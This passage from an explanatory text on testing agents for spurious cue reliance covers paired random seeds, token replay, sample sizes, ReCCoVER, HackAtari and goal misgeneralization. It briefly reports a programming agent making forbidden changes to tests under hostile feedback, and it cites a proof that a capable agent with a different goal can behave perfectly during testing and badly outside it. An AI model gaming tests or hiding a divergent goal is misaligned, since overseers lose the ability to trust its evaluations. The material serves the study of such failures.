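Moving the pill at random supplies the missing combinations and makes the pill's location independent of the floor, so counting left turns would give the right answer on average. The formula still helps by removing chance imbalances. A's figures of 0.536 and 0.527 are both above one half, probably because the "left" floor appeared in slightly more than half of the runs. The formula gives that excess the same weight in both figures, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other.

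### Giving both runs the same luck

Chance adds noise to any comparison between two sets of runs. If Y₁ is the outcome with the edit and Y₀ the outcome without it, the variance of the average difference over n pairs of runs is

[Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)] / n.

With separate random numbers, the covariance is zero. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers, a lucky start tends to help both, which makes the covariance positive and the variance smaller. The expected difference stays the same.

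Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing government policies with and without a basic income. The correlation between paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When both outcomes have the same variance, r paired runs give the same precision as r/(1 − ρ) separate ones, where ρ is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.9 Sharma's 44 paired runs would be as precise as 440 separate ones. In one comparison, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing. Without pairing, it ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing does not improve precision if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative.

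As the enemies in the earlier game example showed, giving both copies the same seed may not be enough, because one extra random draw can shift all the later ones. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, propose calculating each random number from the seed and the name of the event that needs it, such as "enemy 3, step 40". Adding an enemy then leaves the others' numbers alone. They also suggest a placebo check. In an epidemic simulation, this could be a vaccine that doesn't work but makes the program draw an extra random number for each person who receives it. If the epidemic changes, the numbers are out of step. (If it doesn't change, they might still be out of step somewhere else.)

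A language-model agent's results vary by chance because of both its environment and its own choice of words. Giving two runs the same randomness in one doesn't remove the variation from the other. Sakib (2026) studied this in *Luck Is Not Skill* while training an office agent whose tools failed at random. When two runs share a schedule of faults, the variance of the difference between their rewards falls only by the part the schedule explains. If the schedule accounts for a third of the variance in reward, two-thirds of the variance in the difference remains.

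To remove the remaining randomness, a tester has to control how the model picks its words. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and then picks one at random. The Gumbel-max method draws a random number for each token from a fixed distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and chooses the token with the highest total. This still selects tokens with the right probabilities, and the tester can save the random numbers and reuse them.

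Suppose that a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and that the random numbers are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The totals are ln 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.01 for A and ln 0.4 + 0.8 = −0.12 for B, so the model writes A, which has the higher total. If an edit raises A's probability to 0.7, the same random numbers must give A again. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this property counterfactual stability. If the edit instead makes the tokens equally likely, the totals become −0.19 for A and 0.11 for B, so with these random numbers the edit changes the token to B.

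In January 2026, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extended this to an agent that configures a mobile phone network from an operator's written request:

1. Run the agent on the original request and store the random numbers behind every token.
2. Edit the request.
3. Generate the agent's actions again from the edited request, using the stored numbers.
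4. Try the new actions in a simulator of the network, set to conditions that could explain the original outcome.
5. Have the model write its report on the result, again with the stored numbers.

Step 4 needs an estimate of the conditions because a real network has no seed to save. Farzaneh and colleagues trained a second neural network to infer the conditions from the agent's actions and their results.

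A language model judged which report best matched what would have happened, as determined by rerunning a more detailed simulation with the original seed. It picked the replayed report in 92 of 100 cases and a report from an independent rerun in the other eight. Independent reruns had different random events from the original run, so they were always likely to match less closely. The result is good evidence that replay can reconstruct a particular occasion, but it doesn't show that independent reruns give a worse estimate of the average effect.

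Sharing random numbers between runs can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate an average. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared different language models on standard tests and needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples when the models shared random numbers. Their theory predicts a gain when the models are similar enough. A tester who makes a small edit to a page is comparing a model with itself, so sharing random numbers ought to help, at least for short answers.

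The Pong agent from earlier shows why. With separate random numbers, the copies with and without the edit would choose different moves 58 per cent of the time. That sounds like a strong dependence, but two unedited copies would differ 46 per cent of the time. With shared Gumbel numbers, the edited and unedited copies differ 23 per cent of the time, and two unedited copies never do. (No way of sharing luck could bring the 23 per cent below the total variation distance, which is 20 per cent.)

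Replay requires the tester to control the model's sampling, which usually means running the model on their own computers. The stored numbers are also tied to positions in the text, so if the edited run inserts one extra word near the beginning, every later word gets the number stored for the word after it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which replays stored numbers to rewrite student work for a different target score, includes a setting for how strongly the replayed noise pulls the new text towards the original.

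### How fast runs drift apart

Two runs of the same language-model agent can diverge even when nobody edits anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents. For one agent, the median pair of runs with the same setup first differed at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, delayed this only to the 56th. The runs still diverged because rounding and the way servers group requests slightly alter the probabilities. In one pair, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One of the two runs ended up fixing the code, and the other broke it.

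Bellibatlu and colleagues got exact repeats at temperature zero on their setup, so not every setup has this problem. A tester can check for it by running the unedited version a few times.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, measured the drift after an edit. Their agent used live websites and chose each action from a list. They removed its chosen action from the list, ran the agent again, and followed both runs. Page similarity here is the number of words that appear on both pages divided by the number that appear on either.

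| Steps after the edit | Pairs with the same action | Page similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 22.2% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 0.67 |

One step after the edit, most pairs were taking different actions on rather different pages. This edit was unusually disruptive because removing the chosen action forces the agent to do something else. Aghzal and colleagues also don't report how often two unedited runs agreed, so we can't tell how much of the difference the edit caused.

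Drift between the two copies doesn't invalidate a comparison of final outcomes over many runs. But to isolate the action's direct response to the variable, a tester has to measure it immediately, as in a simulator, or return both copies to the same state before each comparison.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid replay in *Knowing When to Intervene*. At every suitable decision in a run, they flip a virtual coin to decide whether to make a change, then let the run continue. The changes included having somebody review an agent's proposed action before it took effect and giving a programming agent hostile feedback after a failed attempt. A single run with ten such decisions provides ten small experiments, and the tester can compare the outcomes for different kinds of decision. For example, hostile feedback made the agent more likely to make forbidden changes to the tests in certain situations,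 such as when it had nearly finished and the tests contradicted each other.

The effect of a change at one decision depends on what happens at later ones. Reviewing a cancelled order may matter less if somebody will also review the next step and could catch the mistake. Sawarni and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect when later changes continue at random from the effect when no more changes follow. The randomised runs give the first effect directly. Estimating the second requires extra assumptions about how the effects behave, because if ten decisions remain, only one run in 1,024 will happen to have no further changes.

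### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that a shopping agent chooses a product in 20 per cent of runs, and a tester wants to know whether an added sentence raises this to 30 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the sentence does nothing and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With separate random numbers, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

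n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. Here p₀ is 0.2, p₁ is 0.3, and p̄ is their average, 0.25. The first product in the brackets is 1.96 × 0.612 = 1.200, the second is 0.84 × 0.608 = 0.511, and their sum is 1.711. Squaring the sum gives 2.93, and dividing that by 0.1² gives about 293 runs in each condition, or 586 in all.

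Large effects need far fewer runs than small ones, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 20 to 70 per cent takes about 15 runs per condition, so the 30 responses that Karvonen and colleagues collected were enough to detect the 50-point changes they were looking for. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks typically takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

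Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In paired runs, only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about the edit's effect. McNemar's test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues used to compare temperature settings on the same tasks, checks whether those pairs favour one direction more than fair coin flips plausibly would. If shared randomness worked so well that the sentence only turned a "no" into a "yes", 10 per cent of the pairs would change, all in the same direction. Six such changes out of six would be enough to detect the effect, since six flips of a fair coin all land the same way only 3 per cent of the time. About 80 pairs have an 80 per cent chance of containing at least six changes. That is 160 runs instead of 586, although the changes in real pairs will rarely all go in the same direction.

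All these calculations assume the runs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. Three hundred runs on one product page give a precise estimate for that page, but a claim about shopping in general needs many pages, and similar pages provide less information than the same number of different ones. Likewise, ten Pong frames from a single rally are nearly identical, so they provide little more information than one.

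### Cues that work together

An agent may need two cues to agree. Imagine a third agent in the T-maze that turns right only if the floor and the pill both indicate right:

| | Pill on the left | Pill on the right |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" floor | Goes left | Goes left |
| "Right" floor | Goes left | Goes right |

Suppose the tester starts with both cues on "left". Changing the floor alone or moving the pill alone has no effect, so the tester might conclude that the agent uses neither cue, although together they completely determine what it does. If the tester had started with both cues on "right", either change would have sent the agent left.

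Testing all four combinations of pill position and floor solves this. Moving the pill to the right raises the chance of a right turn by ½, averaged over the two floors. Changing the floor from "left" to "right" also raises it by ½, averaged over the two pill positions. The interaction is the effect of moving the pill when the floor is "right" minus the effect when the floor is "left", which here is 1 − 0 = 1.

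Averages alone would not have been enough. An agent that turns right if either cue indicates right also has average effects of ½ and ½, but its interaction is −1. So does an agent that tosses a coin to decide which cue to follow, except that its interaction is 0. (The agents that Déletang and colleagues tested don't leave this doubt. An average effect of 0.98 is possible only if the floor nearly always decides the outcome, wherever the pill is.)

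Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many runs, because its standard error is twice as large when every combination gets the same number of runs. With more than a few cues, it is more practical to set them all at random in each run, as the ACES shopping study did, and estimate interactions only for the pairs the tester has reason to expect to interact.

### Testing many features

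If a tester tries 20 features that have no effect, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 features has to pass at 0.25 per cent. In the shopping example, this raises the number of runs per condition from 293 to about 558. The increase is smaller if the tester chooses a few main comparisons beforehand. Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected for six tests, covering three kinds of measure on each of two models, and presented their other comparisons as description only.

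The correction controls false alarms, but it doesn't correct the estimated sizes of the effects. Chance has probably inflated the largest of 20 measured effects, so it will tend to be smaller when somebody measures it again. A tester who finds a feature this way should therefore estimate the size of its effect from a second set of runs, in states that weren't used to choose the feature.

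## Deciding whether the dependence is spurious

A second set of runs can confirm that an agent's action depends on a feature, but not whether it should. Suppose one driving agent brakes for pedestrians and another brakes for a light on the dashboard. Removing the pedestrian might change the first agent's actions just as much as switching off the light changes the second's. To call only the second dependence spurious, a tester needs a standard, separate from the measurements, for what should matter in that situation.

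### What should matter

The usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation doesn't suit agents very well. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as a correlation that arises by coincidence or because an outside variable affects both things. By this definition, a toothpaste's rating is spuriously correlated with how much the next customer will like it. Both depend on the toothpaste's quality, and raising the rating wouldn't improve it. But a shopping agent that ignored ratings for this reason would serve its customer badly.

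Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined what researchers mean by "spurious" in practice. Only 12 of the 287 papers they classified used a causal definition. Far more used one or more of four practical standards: whether the correlation would hold on new data (126 papers), whether the feature was relevant to the task (104), whether using the feature could do harm (80), and whether a person would use it (53).

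These standards match for some features and conflict for others. If a customer asks for the cheapest of several identical products, the agent should choose by price. If the customer wants something that would suit a typical person, price should still count, but nobody can say exactly how much. In that case, a tester can fault an agent for preferring to pay more, but not for caring about price slightly more than the tester does.

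An agent should take ratings into account if they come from real customers. Allouah and colleagues counted it as an error when an agent passed over a product rated 0.1 higher than the rest, which is fair because the products were otherwise identical. On a real page, one rating might be based on twelve reviews and another on ten thousand, and ignoring a difference of 0.1 could be wise. On a site full of paid reviews, a dependence on ratings would fail the standard of holding on new data.

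Page position is the most disputed of the three. Allouah and colleagues placed the products at random, so position carried no information, and an agent that favoured the top row was relying on something spurious. But many real shops put the best matches first, so the top product is probably a better match on average, and a hurried person might reasonably choose it. Position still doesn't make a product better, and if sellers can pay for the top row, an agent that favours it could cost its customer money.

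Sometimes an agent's training doesn't determine which feature is spurious. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both colour and shape identified the goal during training, so choosing the gem was wrong only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

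A tester should therefore write down the standard for a particular situation before running the test. For example, the tester might write, "For this customer and this page, moving a product to another row should not change the choice." The tester should also specify which changes the agent has to respond to, because ignoring the right feature is as much a fault as following the wrong one.

### Why a score can fall

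With a standard like this, a change in the agent's next action is fairly easy to judge. A fall in score is harder to judge, because an agent can do badly in a changed world without having relied on the suspected cue. The change may have made the task harder or impossible. The agent may do worse in any unfamiliar world, whichever feature the tester changes. Or it may be pursuing a different goal just as competently as before.

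To check how difficult the changed task is, someone or something else has to attempt it. This could be a person, a program that calculates the best possible result, or an agent trained in the changed world, like the comparison agents in Amidar.

As described earlier, we can control for novelty by making an equally large change to something that shouldn't matter. Predicting a particular mistake is an even better test. An agent that follows a cue should go where the cue indicates, as Déletang and colleagues' floor-following agent did in the T-shaped maze, whereas an agent that is only confused by novelty could go wrong in any direction.

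To find out whether the agent is pursuing a different goal, the tester can score the same runs by that goal. An agent that no longer collects coins but still reaches the end of every level has kept its skills. Pursuing a different goal often overlaps with spurious reliance, because the agent may be heading for a place when it should be heading for an object. It's still worth distinguishing from lost competence, because Langosco and colleagues argue that it may be more dangerous. An agent that has kept its skills can use them to bring about very bad outcomes, they argue, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

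### Comparing policies trained without the cue

Gajcin and Dusparic built a control for difficulty into ReCCoVER, their 2022 method for detecting spurious reliance before an agent goes into use. The method has four stages:

1. Find the critical states. ReCCoVER takes the agent's estimate V(s) of the future reward from each state s. It keeps the states in which V(s) is higher than V(s′) for every state s′ that a single action could lead to. These peaks usually come just before a reward, such as when a taxi is about to let out its passenger.
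2. Build altered worlds. Start from a critical state, set one feature to a new value, and keep the result if it is novel enough.
3. Train comparison policies. A single network learns a separate policy for each chosen set of features. In each training episode, the program picks one of these sets at random and blanks out all the other features.
4. Run the agent and the comparison policies in each altered world for a few steps. If a comparison policy earns much more than the agent, flag the state.

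If the task is impossible in an altered world, every policy should fail there. But if a policy that never had the cue succeeds where the agent fails, the task was possible, and the agent's use of the cue becomes a likely explanation for its failure.

ReCCoVER measures novelty by counting how often a state occurs in a record of the agent's behaviour. A state that occurs n times has novelty 1/√n, and one that never occurs has novelty 1. Gajcin and Dusparic required a novelty above 0.9, which excludes any state that occurs more than once, since two occurrences give 0.71. The records were short, with 920 transitions in one task and 1,500 in the other, so a state could count as novel even if the agent had visited it many times in training.

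Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on two agents that they had deliberately trained to be confused. The first drove a taxi on a five-by-five grid, picking up a passenger and taking them to a destination. The agent also received a description of the passenger that was highly correlated with the destination. During training, Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the destination, which forced the agent to rely on the description.

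ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, built an average of 8.81 altered worlds for each, and flagged four, one for each possible destination. In all four, the taxi had arrived and was about to let the passenger out. When the altered world had a different destination, the agent did badly, while a comparison policy that received the destination but not the description did much better. The agent did badly because its action didn't change when the destination did, so a tester who edited only the destination and looked for changed actions would have found nothing.

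The second agent drove behind another car towards a traffic light. This time, Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the light, so the agent learned to copy the car in front. ReCCoVER found two critical states, with an average of 14 altered worlds each, and flagged one. In the altered world, the light was red but the car in front drove on, and the agent followed it. A comparison policy that didn't receive the other car's action stopped at the light. However, that policy couldn't have handled the whole task, because a driver needs to know what the car in front is doing to avoid hitting it. The dependence on the other car is therefore spurious when the agent is deciding whether to cross a red light, but not when it needs to brake for that car.

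Gajcin and Dusparic then trained new agents to use the better set of features in the flagged situations, and ReCCoVER flagged nothing in the new agents. This result is fairly convincing for the taxi task. In the traffic task, however, they also changed the training so that the car in front sometimes ran the red light, and this new experience might have fixed the fault on its own. ReCCoVER also found only one critical state for the new traffic agent, so the second check covered less than the first.

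Because the confusion was planted and complete, the experiments show that ReCCoVER can detect an agent that ignores the proper feature altogether. They don't show how often it would detect an agent that relies only partly on a cue, or how often it would raise a false alarm. With an ordinary agent, a comparison policy might also outperform the agent simply because it is a better policy. In the taxi task, the comparison policy's network had twice as many hidden units as the agent's.

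The comparison policies are also a weaker control for novelty than for difficulty. Suppose that an ordinary taxi agent, with no planted fault, fails when the description and the destination disagree. To that agent, the combination is new. To a policy that never receives the description, the same world looks like any other trip to that destination. Its success proves that the trip was possible, but the agent could have failed because the combination was strange. (The planted agent doesn't raise this doubt, because the scrambling had already exposed it to every combination.)

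### Games made easier

An agent may do worse in an altered game because the game has become harder, so Blüml and colleagues made tasks easier. Their collection of altered Atari games, HackAtari, includes the frozen opponent in Pong and more than 200 other variations. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars that a chicken has to dodge while crossing the road are all parked. If an agent does worse in this version, added difficulty can hardly be the cause.

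Blüml and colleagues checked that the variations were easier, or at least no harder, by having people play 15 games and one variation of each. Each participant practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played its variation for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

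People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms Pac-Man, where it rearranged the maze. The agents had trained only on the original games. The table shows scores before and after the change in five of the games.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars parked | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
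| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA held up best of the ordinary networks, but Blüml and colleagues report that even its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. Their measure first subtracts the score of an agent that plays at random. Applying this measure to the published scores gives the same count, but one of the ten games is Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. Bowling counts as a fall because the random agent's score rose more, from 63 to 90. Without the subtraction, IMPALA lost more than half its score on nine games.

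Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human results support part of this argument, since they make it hard to blame the agents' drops in performance on difficulty. But they don't rule out novelty as the cause. People know what parked cars are, so the version of Freeway with parked cars is less new to them than to the agents. The participants also always played the original game first, so they had more practice when they played the variation, and the instructions for Freeway told them that the cars would be stopped. They were beginners with low scores, so they had a lot of room to improve.

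An agent could therefore have failed just because the game was unfamiliar. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, reports that irrelevant variables can hurt the performance of simple linear methods in new situations, even when those variables were uncorrelated with anything useful. This kind of failure can happen simply because training never taught the agent to ignore a feature, whereas a shortcut requires a feature that could be used in place of the proper one during training.

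Some of the variations look more like this second kind. Blüml and colleagues say that people often don't notice the moved shields in Space Invaders, yet DQN lost almost 90 per cent of its score when the shields shifted by three pixels. It's hard to say what the shields' exact position would be a shortcut for. The agent may have memorised where to stand. In Boxing, turning the player's figure red lowered PPO's score from 99 to −1, while an agent that received only the outlines of objects, without colour, scored 96 in both versions. PPO's actions clearly depended on how bright the figure was, but it had never trained with a figure of any other brightness.

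Novelty in general can't explain the whole pattern either, because different agents failed on different changes. When the cars in Freeway were parked, IMPALA did fine and PPO nearly stopped scoring. In another version, "stop all cars edge", PPO scored 39 and IMPALA only 11. If stationary cars were enough to disrupt the agents, both should have scored poorly in both versions. Perhaps some agents had learned to wait for a car to pass, and so waited forever in front of a parked one. This could be tested by parking a single car in the chicken's path and recording whether the agent waits.

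Kangaroo needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her baby, but punching monkeys also earns points, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. Without monkeys, such an agent has nothing to punch. Its behaviour is wrong by the standard of the game's story, but it was doing well by the score it trained on, and it didn't need a spurious cue to do so.

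The HackAtari results show that these agents depend on details that people can do without, and that harder tasks don't explain most of the drops in the agents' performance. Proving that an agent uses a shortcut requires further evidence about the particular game, such as the readable decision tree in Pong.

### A coin in the wrong place

The standard example of an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong thing comes from the game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

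Langosco and colleagues attributed a failure to lack of skill if the agent died or got stuck. If it reached the end but missed the coin, it had pursued a different goal, and they call this failure goal misgeneralization.

Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem, because a coin placed at random often lies on the way to the end. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured how often an agent would pick up a coin that it couldn't see. Without such a baseline, the result of a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), would look like partial success. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The study suggests that its agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

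The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, since the wall is on the right in every ordinary level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going through it every time. So its actions depended on the direction rather than the wall, at least at that point in the level.

PPO, the training method, produces an estimate of the agent's future reward alongside the policy. This estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. A tester who looked only at the estimates would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

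Langosco and colleagues also gave a mathematical test for whether a failing agent is still pursuing a goal. Write τ for everything that happens in a run. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d).

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the run. The second runs over all kinds of policies d, most of which pursue no particular goal. The weights η express how plausible each goal or policy is beforehand. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher, the agent is probably pursuing another goal. In a small gridworld, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 to one that had only memorised a path and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds,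 so for most agents a tester has to name a likely goal and score the runs by it.

Lost skill can also be hard to distinguish from a wrong goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. If the estimates are wrong, an agent may fail to reach its target, which looks like lost skill, and may also accept targets it should have rejected, which looks like a wrong goal.

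Later researchers have mostly studied how much varied experience is needed to prevent the problem. In their own experiments, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

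Mazes have proved harder. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The share needed was about the same in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent in one with cheese on a dish.

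Their explanation is a bound on how much the wrong goal can lower the average score. Suppose that scores on each level lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. Training never finds the perfect policy. If it can end with any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then it can end with one that pursues the wrong goal.

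Abdel Sadek and colleagues controlled for all the main alternative explanations. The mouse still scored highly on ordinary levels, so it had learned the task. On the changed levels it scored highly when measured against the wrong goal, so it hadn't lost its ability to get through mazes. Some of the changed levels were impossible, so they trained other agents only on changed levels to see how high a score was realistic.

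They also tested a remedy, which was to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when only 1 per cent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. It worked less well in the task with keys and chests, where the usual way of estimating the best possible score was unreliable.

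### When nothing changes

When an edit has no effect, how strongly this suggests that the agent doesn't use the feature depends first on the number of runs. If the edit changes the action with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. Thirty runs without a change are therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten, and 300 runs with a rate of one in a hundred. By the same calculation, the CoinRun agent that passed through the wall 114 times out of 114 might still stop there up to 2.6 per cent of the time.

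Before running the test, a tester can decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then report whether the results rule out an effect that large instead of reporting "no effect". This threshold depends on the agent's use, since a dependence that changes one action in a hundred may be harmless in an agent that plays a game but unacceptable in one that drives a car.

A null result also applies only to the situations tested. ReCCoVER left 12 of the taxi agent's 16 critical states unflagged, although the agent ignored the destination everywhere, because in those 12 the agent was about to pick up the passenger, so the destination didn't matter yet. Gajcin and Dusparic followed each altered world for only three steps in the taxi task and one in the traffic task, so they would have missed any mistake that came later. Redundant cues can also produce a null result, because the agent can use one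 when the tester removes the other.

More tests of the same kind may not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an intended goal and another goal that call for the same best behaviour in every setting in some collection, but for very different behaviour in a setting outside it. It proves that a highly capable agent pursuing the other goal will behave perfectly by the intended goal throughout the collection and badly outside it. A tester can't distinguish this agent from one with the intended goal by trying more settings from the collection. The proof shows only that such an agent is possible, not how likely training is to produce one. But it does mean that a tester should next try a world where the two explanations predict different actions, instead of another world where they agree.

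### Other situations, agents and versions

A positive result may also hold only for the situations tested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point the same. Depending on the training, the mouse could succeed with the cheese in some positions and fail in others. A tester who had tried only one position could have reported either that the mouse looks for cheese or that it ignores it, depending on the position.

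A finding about one agent also may not hold for another. In Pong, IMPALA still played well against the frozen opponent, while the other five ordinary networks did very badly. Two agents that fail the same test may fail for different reasons. A claim about a training method needs more than one trained network, because another run of the same method might produce a network that behaves differently. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training with several random seeds and found consistent behaviour, so their result is about the method in that environment.

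Each new version of a commercial language model needs its own test, but testers can reuse the altered worlds, and rerunning a saved set takes much less work than designing it did. The set loses its value if developers train on it, because an agent can learn to handle those particular changes while keeping the habit they were meant to expose. Blüml and colleagues warn that this could happen to HackAtari as more people use it. Testers can guard against it by keeping some of the altered worlds private and making new ones from time to time.
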